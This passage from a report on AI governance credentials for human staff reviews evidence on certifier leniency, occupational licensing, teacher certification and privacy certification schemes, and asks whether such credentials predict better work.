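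New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, but the estimates do not support the conclusion that new AI credentials will be the most lenient in a typical market. A new station with no rivals had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established one. By the study's figures, the new station became the more lenient of the two only when it had five or more rivals nearby, and the average station had 1.6.

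Two other differences weaken the analogy. Stations could not cut their prices, so they had fewer honest ways to win customers than a certifying body has. Car owners, unlike most candidates, want only a pass from a test.

### Sports cards and finer grades

Companies grade the condition of baseball and other sports cards, usually for a fee paid by the card's owner, and a high grade raises the card's sale price. The incentives look as bad as in emissions testing, but the grades still give buyers some information. *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets* (Jin, Kato and List, 2010) reports field experiments in which grades from the first professional grader gave inexperienced traders new information but gave experienced dealers little that they could not see for themselves.

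Employers probably divide in the same way. METR is like the experienced dealer, and a bank hiring its first AI reviewer is like the inexperienced trader. The card study suggests that a certifier can be useful to the bank without being useful to METR, so an employer should not dismiss a credential just because leading safety organisations ignore it.

Jin and colleagues also found that later graders used finer grades and gave more precise signals than the first grader. A newcomer can therefore compete by giving buyers more information, as well as by grading sellers more leniently. A new AI governance exam could do this by printing each holder's score on the certificate or by certifying people at several levels.

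This strategy is easier in the card market. A card does not change after grading, many people can inspect it, and it may change hands often enough for buyers to compare prices across graders. People keep learning and forgetting after an exam, work for one employer at a time, and earn salaries that depend on much more than the exam. If one AI credential were twice as informative as another, employers would take far longer to notice than collectors would with card graders.

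### How leniency can enter an exam

The studies differ in who set the standard and who applied it, which matters more for exams than the size of the effects.

| Market | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | How leniency shows up | Closest equivalent for a credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | Government | Auditor hired by the plant | False readings | An accreditor overlooks a breach |
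| Bond ratings | Rating agency | The same agency | Generous grades | A certifying body sets a low pass mark |
| New York emissions tests | Government | Garage the driver chooses | Manipulated tests | Lax supervision of an exam |
| Sports cards | Grading company | The same company | Not the subject of the study | A certifying body chooses how finely to report results |

Auditors and mechanics had to be lenient one case at a time, and each false reading left evidence that a checker could find. In Gujarat, auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, and Pierce and Snyder found a similar break at the legal threshold in New York's vehicle emissions results. Exam scores would show the same kind of gap if an examiner pushed individual candidates over the pass mark, but not if the examiner lowered the mark for everyone. Looking for such gaps therefore can't detect a pass mark that is too low.

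Leniency in a fixed, computer-scored exam must come from decisions that apply to all candidates. The certifying body can choose easier content, set a lower pass mark, admit less experienced people or allow more retakes. Such decisions are few, and a board usually records them, but each can have a large effect. In the previous section's invented exam, lowering the pass mark of 58 out of 85 by one question would raise the pass rate from about 61% to about 65%. That increase is more than forty times the effect of one extra competitor on a New York garage's pass rate.

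Exam supervision still happens one candidate at a time. A candidate can send somebody else to sit the exam, much as mechanics sometimes pass a polluting car by testing a clean one in its place. The IAPP and ISACA pay testing companies to supervise their exams, so the supervisor's income does not depend on pleasing any one candidate. That is a better arrangement than New York's emissions testing, provided the certifying body wants cheating reported.

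Adding practical tasks to AI governance exams would give markers room to be generous, as auditors and rating analysts can be. Someone marking a candidate's written review of a risk assessment has to decide, for example, whether a partly identified problem deserves credit. The evidence from Gujarat and the bond market therefore applies most directly to practical tasks, which would also give employers the most information about a reviewer's judgement. A certifying body that introduced them would need a second marker who did not know the first marker's score, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings.

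## What research on licensing and voluntary certification has found

People who pass a carefully marked exam may not do better work than people who fail it. Economists have studied whether they do, mostly in occupations that require a licence and occasionally in ones with a voluntary certificate. They have also studied whether a credential raises its holder's pay and whether it keeps other people out of the job. Even a useless exam can raise pay if the law makes it compulsory and few people pass, while an exam that identifies excellent people may not raise their pay if employers ignore it.

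### Pay, and who would have earned more anyway

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) reports a national survey of American workers in which 29% held a licence and 35% held either a licence or a government certificate. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers, but the gain from a government certificate was much smaller. Government certification lets anyone do the work and reserves only a title for people who meet the state's requirements. An AI governance credential gives its holder even less than a government certificate does, because the state reserves neither the work nor a title.

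Part of any pay gap between people with and without a credential may come from selection, because those who get credentials might have earned more anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI governance staff with a credential earn $120,000 on average and those without one earn $100,000. If the credential holders were already more experienced and would have earned $115,000 without it, the credential added only $5,000, a quarter of the gap. A salary survey that reports only the two averages cannot show how much of the gap the credential caused.

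*Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* (Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, 2018) used a larger and more detailed data set than earlier work. After adjusting for occupation and other observed differences, it found that licensed workers still earned more, were more likely to have a job and were more likely to be offered a pension plan. But a survey cannot record everything that an employer notices in an interview, so some selection probably remains. In a summary of the research, Gittleman and colleagues also left open whether the gains came from restricting the supply of workers or from a reputation that the market values.

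An AI governance credential can't legally restrict the supply of workers, so any extra pay would have to come from what holders learned, from employers' trust in the credential, or from selection. The large premiums for licences are therefore a poor guide to what Ben, the bank employee with the AIGP, can expect to earn from it.

Not all research finds that licensing raises wages. *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access* (Redbird, 2017) summarises a study of how state licensing laws in the United States affected some 300 occupations over 30 years. Redbird, a sociologist, found no rise in wages and an increase in the number of people entering the occupations, especially from groups that had been at a disadvantage. The explanation is that a licence replaces informal ways into a job, such as knowing someone, with published requirements that an outsider can meet.

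*A Response to “New Closed Shop”*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, cites earlier studies in which employment fell and wages rose after an occupation became licensed. These results may conflict with Redbird's less than they appear to. New licensing laws often exempt people who already do the job, so a study that follows occupations through a change in the law may end before a shortage of new entrants raises wages. This explanation is a guess, however, and Redbird's 30 years of data should have shown some of the delayed effect.

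Redbird's account of access fits AI governance better than the account of wages does. Employers in AI safety rely heavily on endorsements from people they trust, so a published syllabus and an open exam help applicants who know none of those people. Northwestern University's *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research* also quotes Redbird as saying that licences let an occupation's elite define the proper way to practise, which may limit experiments and slow the growth of knowledge. A voluntary syllabus has less power to do that, but it would have some of the same effect on an employer who hires only people trained on it.

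### What licensing costs workers and customers

To judge whether a licence is worth having, researchers need to weigh better work against higher prices and lost jobs. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, did this for occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants (licensed in Minnesota but not Wisconsin) and opticians (licensed in Texas but not Louisiana). They used data from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that has asked about licences since 2015.

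Kleiner and Soltas measured the share of workers in each occupation who held a licence, and compared states where that share was unusually high with states where it was unusually low. They did this because selection would have distorted a direct comparison of licensed and unlicensed people. Their method controls for anything that raises an occupation's pay in every state or a state's pay in every occupation. The estimates could still be biased if states choose to license an occupation for reasons connected with its pay or size there.

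Kleiner and Soltas estimate that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut employment by 29%. The fall in employment shows that the higher wage did not fully repay workers for the extra training, because otherwise roughly as many people would have chosen the occupation as before. They estimate that it repaid only about 60% of the cost.

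Customers lost less than workers. They valued the licensed service more highly, which offset about 80% of the price increase. Licensing destroyed about 12% of the occupation's surplus, the value that workers and customers together gain from trading. Workers bore about 70% of that loss and customers about 30%.

The calculation relies on customers knowing what the work is worth to them and on nobody else being affected. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge this, and note that passers-by bear some of the risk in construction. AI governance has the same problem. If a reviewer misses a flaw in a bank's credit model, the harm falls on applicants the bank wrongly refuses, and the amount the bank would pay for a better reviewer doesn't reflect most of their loss. A credential that improved reviews could therefore be worth more than employers would pay for it.

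The results also vary by occupation. In occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, Kleiner and Soltas estimate by extrapolation that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. In occupations that no state licenses, such as waiting tables, the estimated effect is zero on average. No state licenses AI governance work yet, because the field is new and legislators have had little time to consider it. The average for cashiers and waiters is therefore weak evidence about AI governance, where a mistake can affect thousands of strangers.

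A voluntary credential should reduce employment much less than a licence does, because people who think it isn't worth the money can work without one. The effect would be similar only if most employers required the credential.

### Home repairs and midwives

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually direct data on quality as customers see it, from a large online platform where people hire professionals for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to *Research*, a summary in the trade magazine JLC. The platform checked professionals' licences and then displayed the result, and the researchers used the timing of that display to measure how much a verified licence affected customers' choices.

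In a working paper, Farronato and colleagues reported that a professional's licensing status mattered little to customers on an online platform next to price and other customers' reviews. They also compared states with strict and lenient rules for the same kind of work, and reported that stricter licensing went with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or with customers being more likely to use the platform again.

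Customers can judge reasonably well whether a dripping tap has been fixed, but few could spot a wiring fault that would start a fire in ten years. The study therefore shows only that stricter rules didn't improve what customers notice. A good AI risk reviewer is valuable mostly for preventing problems, so the study doesn't settle whether a strict credential would help in AI risk review. It also found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. A bank hiring its first AI risk reviewer has no customer reviews to read, so it would have more reason than a homeowner to rely on a credential.

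Early American midwifery is the strongest case for licensing. Between 1900 and 1940, states and cities introduced laws on midwives at different times and with different requirements. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths before and after the laws with deaths in places that had not yet changed their rules. Requiring a licence cut maternal mortality by 7% to 8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. At the American rate in the 1920s, about 700 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, that would be about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

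The gain probably came from excluding or training people who lacked basic knowledge. Infection killed many mothers at the time, and clean hands and instruments prevent much of it, so even a modest standard could save lives. For AI governance, this suggests that an exam on fundamentals would do the most good if many people now doing the work lack them, and less if the serious mistakes come from people who know the fundamentals but still miss something, as the reviewer of the credit model did.

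Kiser found a different result for modern midwifery, using American births from 1989 to 2021, a period when some states began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little sign of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. The licence widened access by giving families a new legal choice of provider. Both studies concern midwife licensing, but it saved lives in the earlier period and mainly increased choice in the later one. A credential's effect depends on what the work was like without it, and no one has measured that for AI governance.

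### Credentials for people employers misjudge

Some workers can gain more from a credential than others. Employers who cannot see applicants' criminal records may guess based on race, which harms Black men who have no record. Many licences exclude people with felony convictions, so employers no longer need to guess about a Black man who holds one of these licences. Blair and Chung tested this idea in several versions of their work over several years.

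*Occupational Licensing Reduces Racial and Gender Wage Gaps* (Blair and Chung, 2017), an early draft, estimated that licensing narrowed the wage gap between Black and white men by 43%. It narrowed the gap between women and white men by 36% to 40%, partly because of the training that comes with some licences. The published study, *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025), uses newly collected data on which licences bar people with criminal records. Black men gained most from those licences. The gain was largest where employers are likely to know least about an applicant, at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which restrict employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring.

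The same reasoning could apply to an AI governance exam, which doesn't reveal criminal records but may reveal other things that employers guess about. A hiring manager may assume that someone without a well-known university or laboratory on their CV knows little about AI. Passing an accredited exam could correct that assumption, and would help this applicant more than someone the manager already trusts.

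The 2017 draft also reports that a certificate raised white men's pay as much as a licence did, but raised the pay of women and Black men by less than a licence did. So voluntary credentials gave employers less information about the workers with most to gain from it, perhaps because many certificates reveal nothing about what employers were guessing.

The cost of a credential, in study and fees, also matters. *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (Blair and Chung, 2020) shows that a free licence screens out nobody and an infinitely expensive one screens out everybody, so the best cost lies in between. Groups that find a licence more expensive to get earn a larger premium from it, because employers learn more about them from it. This signal is useful if the cost is mainly study, since persistence probably matters at work. It is less useful if the cost is $799 in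 exam fees, which some employers cover but a career changer may not be able to afford, because the lack of a credential then partly reflects a lack of money.

In the 2026 hiring experiment described in the first section, an AI skills certificate added only slightly to a candidate's own claim of those skills, which is consistent with the weak results for voluntary certificates. Neither the experiment nor the wage studies can show whether certified people do better work.

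### Teachers who passed and teachers who failed

Researchers have tested this for a voluntary credential in American schools. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, an independent non-profit founded in 1987, certifies experienced teachers as "accomplished". Teachers need a state licence to work in most public schools, but National Board certification is optional. Many states and districts pay a bonus to teachers who pass.

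The National Board's assessment of teachers resembles the job much more closely than a multiple-choice exam on AI governance does. Candidates submit videos of their lessons, samples of pupils' work and written reflections on their teaching, and sit a computer-based test of their subject and how to teach it. *The Signaling, Screening, and Human Capital Effects of National Board Certification* (Barrow, Cavalluzzo and colleagues, 2020) covers a period when candidates had 16 months to complete everything. By 2019 more than 120,000 teachers held the certificate.

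Barrow and colleagues distinguish three ways National Board certification could be useful. It could work as a signal, if certified teachers are better than those without the certificate. It could work as a screen, if the teachers who pass are better than those who apply and fail. Preparing for it could also make people better teachers, whether or not they pass. Certification can be an accurate signal even if the exam does not identify better teachers. If only excellent teachers applied and the National Board picked the winners by lottery, certified teachers would still be better than average.

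*Can Teacher Quality Be Effectively Assessed?* (Goldhaber and Anthony, 2007), one of the first large studies, used records of elementary schools in North Carolina. Pupils of teachers who earned the certificate made larger gains than pupils of teachers who applied and failed, so the assessment did separate stronger applicants from weaker ones. But principals do not assign pupils to teachers at random, so the study had to rely on statistical adjustments. A principal might reward a certified teacher with an easy class, or give that teacher the pupils who most need help.

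A study in Los Angeles removed this problem. Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues (2008), in *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness*, matched 99 teachers who had applied to the National Board with 99 who never had. Each pair taught the same grade in the same school and had similar experience. The principal drew up two class lists, and the researchers randomly decided which teacher got which. They then compared the pupils' scores on standard tests after a year. J-PAL's *Certification, Teacher Effectiveness, and Student Learning in the United States*, from a research network that runs randomised trials, gives the main results:

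| Comparison | Difference in pupils' test scores |
|---|---|
| Certified teachers and teachers who never applied | No significant difference |
| Teachers who failed and teachers who never applied | No detectable difference |
| Certified teachers and teachers who failed | 0.22 standard deviations in maths, 0.19 in language arts |

A difference of 0.22 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the middle of a ranking of 100 pupils to about 41st place. In the table, certified teachers did better than the teachers who failed, but neither group differed measurably from the non-applicants. These results can be compatible, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose certified teachers did better than non-applicants by 0.10, teachers who failed did worse by 0.12, and each estimate has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 0.07. Researchers usually want a result to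 be at least about twice its standard error. Neither 0.10 nor 0.12 is that large, but the 0.22 gap between the two groups is, because its standard error is about 0.10.

So the assessment separated stronger applicants from weaker ones, but a Los Angeles principal would have learned little from the certificate when choosing between a certified teacher and an equally experienced one who had never applied. Knowing who had failed would have been more useful, but few teachers disclose that. An AI governance credential could have the same flaw as long as many experienced people never take the exam. Its holders might be clearly better than people who failed but no better than job applicants who never took it.

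A pass mark also discards information. The National Board scored candidates on a scale from 87 to 437 and certified those who reached 275. Cantrell and colleagues found that pupils of highly rated applicants did better than those of the comparison teachers, and pupils of poorly rated applicants did worse, so the score helped predict pupils' results in a way that a pass alone did not. They tested each of the ten component scores separately and concluded that several changes would improve the assessment's predictions.

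A study like the one in Los Angeles could settle arguments that a job analysis cannot. In the earlier example, two defensible ways of using the same survey gave legal definitions either 60% or 38% of an exam. Researchers could test whether people who score well on legal definitions do better work, and a certifying body could weight the questions accordingly.

Cantrell and colleagues got similar estimates from pairs of teachers whose classes had not been assigned at random. That gives some reassurance about the studies based on school records, at least where researchers can adjust for years of earlier test scores. As an alternative to the certificate, the researchers also used pupils' earlier scores to estimate each teacher's past effect, and teachers with higher estimates again got better results after the random assignment. They suggested combining such records with the exam.

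Results for older pupils are weaker. Barrow and colleagues used four years of records from Kentucky and from Chicago's public high schools. About 7% of Kentucky's teachers held the certificate, compared with 2% nationally. Having a certified teacher helped pupils modestly in 10th or 11th grade and not at all in 8th or 9th. Teachers who passed were at best slightly more effective than those who failed.

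Barrow and colleagues compared each teacher with the same teacher in other years and found that preparing for the assessment brought no improvement in teaching. Earlier studies, including Goldhaber and Anthony's, had found that teachers became slightly less effective while they were applying, possibly because the portfolio took so much time. These findings weaken the earlier argument that candidates gain from studying even for an imperfect credential, although experienced teachers may have had less to learn than newcomers to AI governance do.

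A study of teachers in Washington State found that certified teachers were more effective than others overall, according to the Fordham Institute's *National board certification and teacher effectiveness*. But teachers who failed their first attempt and passed later were less effective than those who passed the first time, and the researchers found no evidence that they were more effective than uncertified teachers, except in middle-school maths. The first attempt was therefore a better guide to effectiveness than later ones. An employer who sees "AIGP" on a CV cannot tell how many attempts the holder needed, and a certifying body that sells retakes has little reason to disclose the number.

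These findings about teacher certification rest mainly on pupils' test scores. A National Academies review found only one study that looked at other outcomes, such as motivation or attendance. Certificates might identify teachers with strengths that the tests miss. Still, the National Board did not mark the tests, so the scores gave researchers an independent measure of outcomes, which AI governance lacks.

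A modest signal can be useful when better evidence is unavailable. In *National Board Certification as a Signal of Cooperating Teacher Quality*, Goldhaber, Krieg and colleagues (2025) considered the certificate as a way to choose mentors for trainee teachers, because the people who choose mentors can rarely see measures of the mentors' past effect on pupils. A bank without an AI expert is in a similar position.

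### Running the teachers' test on AI governance staff

The teacher studies tested predictive validity, which is easier to check for a voluntary credential than for a licence. People who fail a licensing exam cannot practise, so researchers cannot observe how they would have performed. People who fail the AIGP can still review AI systems, just as unsuccessful National Board applicants can still teach.

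Researchers would need the certifying body's scores, including those of candidates who failed, and the candidates' permission to use them. They would also need employers to assign work at random. Otherwise, a bank might send its riskiest systems to its certified reviewers, who would then have more incidents on their record than its other reviewers.

The largest obstacle is choosing what to count. Incidents are the outcome that matters, but they are too rare to be a practical measure. In the earlier invented example, one system in fifty causes a visible incident within a year, and a reviewer handles twenty systems. Assuming a careful reviewer halves the risk, the table shows how much work a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between people who passed and people who failed, at the usual statistical threshold.

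| What the researchers count | Assumed difference | Work needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Everyone who passed is careful, nobody who failed is | About 2,300 reviews, or 116 reviewers for a year |
| Incidents | 60% of those who passed are careful, and 40% of those who failed | About 58,000 reviews, or 2,900 reviewers for a year |
| Flaws planted in test files | Those who passed find 60%, and those who failed find 50% | About 70 reviewers with ten files each |

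The second row is more realistic than the first, because no exam sorts people perfectly, but a study of that kind isn't feasible for a young profession. Planting flaws, as in the third row, makes a study feasible. Researchers would write files for invented AI systems, put one serious problem in each (such as test data that omits the customers most at risk), and count how many problems each reviewer reported. The calculation assumes that reviewers' true success rates vary by about 15 percentage points around their group's average. Recruiting 140 people would be easier than running the Los Angeles study, which needed 198 teachers and their classes.

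People search harder when they know that a file contains a problem. Employers could reduce this effect by mixing planted files into normal work, provided that staff had agreed in advance to occasional tests. Someone other than the exam's writers would also have to prepare the files, or the study would show only that one test predicts another by the same people.

Large employers could check for themselves whether a credential predicts job performance, without any certifying body. The Fordham Institute's *The effectiveness of Los Angeles's new teacher hiring and screening process* summarises a study of how the Los Angeles school district hires teachers. When applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in the screening became teachers, their measured effect on pupils' English results was higher by 16% of a standard deviation. Among elementary teachers, the odds of an unsatisfactory rating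 were as much as 73% lower. An audit firm that hires a hundred people a year could record who holds which AI credential, give everyone the same test files after six months, and compare the results of those with and without each credential.

Certifying bodies have mixed incentives to take part in research on their credentials. The National Board supplied data to Barrow and colleagues and was a partner in the Los Angeles research, and the results called its bonuses into question. A body is more likely to want a study if it expects a flattering result than if it doubts its own exam. Agreeing in advance to publish whatever the researchers found would help employers tell which bodies are confident in their exams.

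Evidence on whether credential holders do better work cannot yet exist for the newest AI credentials. ISC2 has not yet written its exam, and ISACA began selling the AAIR only in April 2026, so few holders have worked long enough since passing for anyone to judge their performance. The AIGP, which went on sale in March 2024, is the most likely to be studied first. An employer who wants to know whether AIGP holders do better work can ask the IAPP whether it has compared scores with later performance, whether the comparison included people who failed, and who did the analysis.

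## What the history of privacy certification shows

The AIGP is too new for anyone to have compared its holders' work with that of other AI governance staff, but the IAPP has certified privacy staff since 2004. Privacy work was then a young occupation with no licence and few experienced people, much as AI governance is now. The IAPP's first credential, the CIPP, now appears in about a third of American privacy job postings. Regulators in France and Spain have also set up public certification schemes.

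### How the CIPP came to lead its field

Few organisations employed a privacy officer in 2000, when the IAPP had about 100 members. McGrail's *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight* recounts that when a human resources director at Fleet Bank suggested the job to the woman who became the association's first chair, she replied, "What's that?" Bryant's *Celebrating 20 years* reports that the association had 300 members by December 2002.

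The IAPP created the CIPP in 2004. Saunders, in *IAPP Certifications Granted ANSI Accreditation Under International ISO Standard*, calls it the first certification offered to privacy professionals. The association went on to sell versions for US, European and Canadian law, and for government work. It added a credential for privacy programme managers (CIPM) in 2013 and one for engineers (CIPT) in 2014. Separate exams make sense because privacy law differs between countries, but they also give existing credential holders another one to buy.

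The IAPP had 6,000 members at its tenth anniversary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *IAPP*, and 10,000 in 2012. In August 2015, eleven years after the CIPP first went on sale, the IAPP announced that ANSI had accredited four of its credentials (IAPP, 2015). The IAPP left out the Canadian and government versions of the CIPP because too few people had taken them.

A credential can earn accreditation while it is still new. The CIPT was on the accredited list the year after its launch, whereas the AIGP was still unaccredited two and a half years after going on sale. The delay would be reasonable if the IAPP lacks test data or is waiting for the AIGP's syllabus to settle.

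By 2022 the IAPP had more than 75,000 members. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer and long-standing member, told Bryant for an article on the IAPP's own site that it was one of the few associations people must take part in to belong to their profession. He meant this as praise, but it also implies that newcomers face an entry requirement that no law imposes.

### What the GDPR did to demand

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 37 requires a data protection officer at public authorities and at organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. The officer advises on the law and monitors whether the organisation follows it. Officers must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but the GDPR names no credential that proves it.

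The IAPP's income shows how much this mattered to a certifying body. Its programme revenue, which covers products such as courses, exams and conferences, rose from $27.6 million in 2017 to $49.1 million in 2019, according to ProPublica. Earlier years are harder to compare. The IAPP reported $4.5 million of contributions in 2016 and almost none in 2017, probably because it moved some income from contributions to programme revenue, so the table adds the two categories together.

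| Year | Programme revenue and contributions | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $14.9 million | 27% |
| 2015 | $17.3 million | 16% |
| 2016 | $19.0 million | 10% |
| 2017 | $27.6 million | 45% |
| 2018 | $41.3 million | 49% |
| 2019 | $49.1 million | 19% |

The IAPP's annual revenue growth was slowing until the GDPR's adoption, then more than quadrupled. If growth had stayed at 10% a year, the IAPP would have taken in about $25 million in 2019, roughly half its actual revenue. Other events, such as California passing its own privacy law in 2018, may also have helped.

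Membership grew in the same way. In a background note from about 2018, the IAPP reported that it had more than 45,000 members and had grown by 45% in each of the previous two years, which it attributed to the GDPR and to wider attention to privacy. At those rates, it had about 21,000 members in 2016, so it had grown by about 21% a year from 2012 to 2016. The IAPP also reported selling more than 18,000 exams in a single year, when about 21,000 people held one of its certifications. The European version of the CIPP sold best, even in the United States.

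One new IAPP member was a project manager at a European telecommunications association who looked after its members' data and had no formal privacy training. She told McGrail that she joined because a member of the telecommunications association recommended the IAPP, and she signed up for GDPR training. Buyers like her have a deadline and little basis for comparing courses, so they tend to choose a provider they have heard of.

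The best argument for the private credential is that it was ready when demand rose. The IAPP had spent more than a decade building a syllabus, courses and exams before European law created a rush for them. France, by contrast, did not approve a certifying body under its public scheme until July 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect.

The IAPP's four main privacy exams were already accredited before the rush of buyers between 2016 and 2019. The IAPP had a strong opportunity to make the exams easier in those years, because new buyers were plentiful and inexperienced, but an unexplained drop in difficulty would have broken the accreditation standard's rules. If a law on AI sets off a similar rush, the AIGP will not have that protection unless the IAPP gets it accredited first.

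Even so, most data protection officers probably hold no IAPP credential. More than 700,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer by 2023, according to IAPP research cited in the European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The IAPP says it has awarded 100,000 certifications worldwide since it began. Some officers serve several organisations, so these figures do not give an exact share, but they suggest that a credential can lead its market even when most people in the occupation do not hold it.

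After a rush of demand, an association still has the costs it took on. The IAPP's spending rose from $17.9 million in 2016 to $39.5 million in 2019. In 2020 its programme revenue fell by 41%, presumably because the pandemic stopped conferences, and no longer covered its spending of $31.2 million. Membership growth slowed to about 14% a year between 2018 and 2022. An association in that position has good reason to look for another field that needs a credential, whether or not the exam it then writes is good.

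### The French and Spanish schemes

Regulators in France and Spain also saw that employers would struggle to recognise expert knowledge. Each regulator writes the rules for a certification scheme and lets private certifying bodies run the exams and charge for them.

Spain moved first, when its regulator, the AEPD, signed an agreement with ENAC, the national accreditor, in July 2017. The two renewed it eight years later, and the AEPD's *Resolución de 17 de julio de 2025* (2025) says the purpose is to give security and reliability to privacy professionals and the organisations that appoint them. Only ENAC accredits the certifying bodies, which pay its fees and must meet ISO/IEC 17024 and the scheme's own requirements.

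The French regulator, the CNIL, published its scheme in September 2018 after a consultation that drew nearly 200 contributions. It also held meetings with French officers' associations, about ten certifying bodies and the IAPP.

| | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | CNIL | AEPD |
| Who may take the exam | People with two years' experience, plus 35 hours of training if that experience is not in data protection | People with experience, recognised training or both |
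| Exam | At least 100 multiple-choice questions, 30% of them practical cases | Sample exam has 75 questions on general law and 45 on accountability, plus a third section |
| Who supplies the questions | Each certifying body, with review by the CNIL | The scheme's own question bank |
| Accreditation of the certifying body | ISO/IEC 17024, at first in any existing field | ISO/IEC 17024, for this scheme |

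French candidates for privacy certification need 75% overall and at least 50% in each of three fields. Each certifying body writes its own questions, so the difficulty can vary even though the pass mark is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidates average 72 out of 100 on one body's exam and 78 on another's, with a standard deviation of 9 on each. About 37% would reach the 75% pass mark on the first exam, and about 63% on the second.

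The CNIL can monitor certifying bodies' exams. The bodies must send it their questions and answers when they apply, and their pass rates every six months. Its observers may also sit in on exams. The CNIL would at least be able to question an unusually high pass rate, which an employer can't do with a private credential whose issuer publishes no pass rate.

Spain's arrangement leaves less room for leniency. ISMS Forum's *Formulario DC01 Información Candidato CDPD*, a form for candidates from an association that certifies data protection officers, explains that the certifying body only assesses whether people meet the requirements and does not set them. The AEPD's *Publicación examen de muestra* offers a practice exam of questions that had been among the most used in the scheme's bank. The AEPD published it at the certifying bodies' request, so that candidates would know what to expect. Because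 the bodies share the same questions, one that wants more customers has to compete on price, service or convenience.

Candidates' fees still fund the two schemes. French certifying bodies set their own prices, and one of them, CESI, offers a half-price second attempt to people who fail (*Règles spécifiques de certification des compétences du DPO*, 2025). These bodies therefore earn retake fees, as the IAPP does, but they cannot decide who may apply, and they cannot lower the 75% threshold.

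The French rules differ most from private practice at renewal. A certificate lasts three years, and to renew it the holder must pass a new exam and show a year of recent, relevant work that an employer or client confirms. The IAPP lets AIGP holders renew with attendance credits. The French regulator can require an exam because it does not depend on renewal fees for its income.

Retesting need not be expensive. PECB, which also sells its own data protection officer credential, charges $500 to renew the French one, or about $167 a year. An AIGP non-member pays somewhat less, $125 a year, to renew without an exam.

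Both schemes are voluntary, and private credentials continue beside them. The CNIL still lets certifying bodies certify data protection officers under rules it has not approved. In Spain, APEP's *Requisitos para la certificación de Delegado de Protección de Datos* (2023) sets out the privacy association's own scheme, which the association updated years after the regulator's appeared. But a private credential does not exempt its holder from the official assessment. The French exam is compulsory for every candidate, and the Spanish scheme accepts only an assessment by an ENAC-accredited body as proof of competence, according to ENAC's *Entrevista a Mar España*.

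The public certificate appeals to organisations because it helps them defend their choice of data protection officer. Kiwa's *Preguntas frecuentes DPD* recommends it because organisations must be able to document that their appointee meets the GDPR's requirements. Although Kiwa sells the certification, its argument is reasonable. A private credential could serve the same purpose, but a regulator would find it harder to dismiss a certificate issued under its own rules.

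It is unclear how common certification is among data protection officers. Certifying bodies send the CNIL an updated register of certified people every six months, but the CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026), a survey of 2,390 French officers, does not report how many hold the certificate.

### Whether certified privacy staff do better

Saunders reports that the IAPP's 2015 salary survey found certification to be the strongest indicator of higher salary and achievement in privacy. But the IAPP sells the certification, and the people who buy it might have earned more anyway. The survey also doesn't measure whether certification made anyone's data safer.

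Regulators, who do not have that commercial interest, have surveyed data protection officers. In the largest survey, in 2023, 25 European authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies. Most officers said they had the skills and knowledge they needed, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The regulators still listed insufficient expert knowledge among the problems they found.

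The method limits what anyone can conclude from these replies. Organisations supplied 15,108 of them and, the EDPB warns, may have presented their compliance more favourably than their officers would have. One authority collected 10,257 answers and another only 10, but the European averages count each authority equally. The questionnaire also did not ask about an organisation's size or the kind of data it handled, so researchers could not compare officers in similar jobs.

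French data give a stronger reason to distrust self-assessment. Afpa, a training agency, surveyed 1,811 data protection officers in 2021 for its *Évolution de la fonction de Délégué à la Protection des Données* (2022). A third had received no data protection training since 2016. Officers who spent a quarter or less of their time on the role had less training and more trouble understanding the GDPR than those who spent most of their time on it. Yet they reported fewer difficulties and less stress in the job. Afpa suggests that they may have had a weaker grasp of what the law expected.

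Another French study, the CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025), analysed answers from 3,625 data protection officers, of whom 42% said that their role helped the company win tenders. Officers reported more benefits in large companies and in companies that saw compliance as an opportunity. The study did not test certification, but it shows that a study of certification would have to separate the effect of the exam from the effect of the employer. Companies that take compliance seriously give their officers more time and resources, and they are probably also more willing to pay for an exam, so certified officers would look better even if the exam had taught them nothing.

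No published study appears to have compared the work of certified and uncertified privacy staff, more than twenty years after the first CIPP. The CNIL may be best placed to do it, since it keeps a register of certified people and is notified by organisations of their officers. Its fines are too rare to be a useful measure, as it issued only 87 in 2024, about one for every 400 officers in France. Counting data breaches could mislead, because a good officer may report breaches that a careless one never notices. Inspecting a random sample of organisations with and without certified officers would be slower but more informative.

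### What carried over to AI

The IAPP extended its privacy business to AI with few changes. It now describes its mission as covering privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility, and sells the AIGP beside the CIPP. Pearson delivers the exams, and members can earn credits at meetings of more than 160 local chapters. Companies have made the same move. PECB, for example, now certifies people in data protection and in ISO/IEC 42001.

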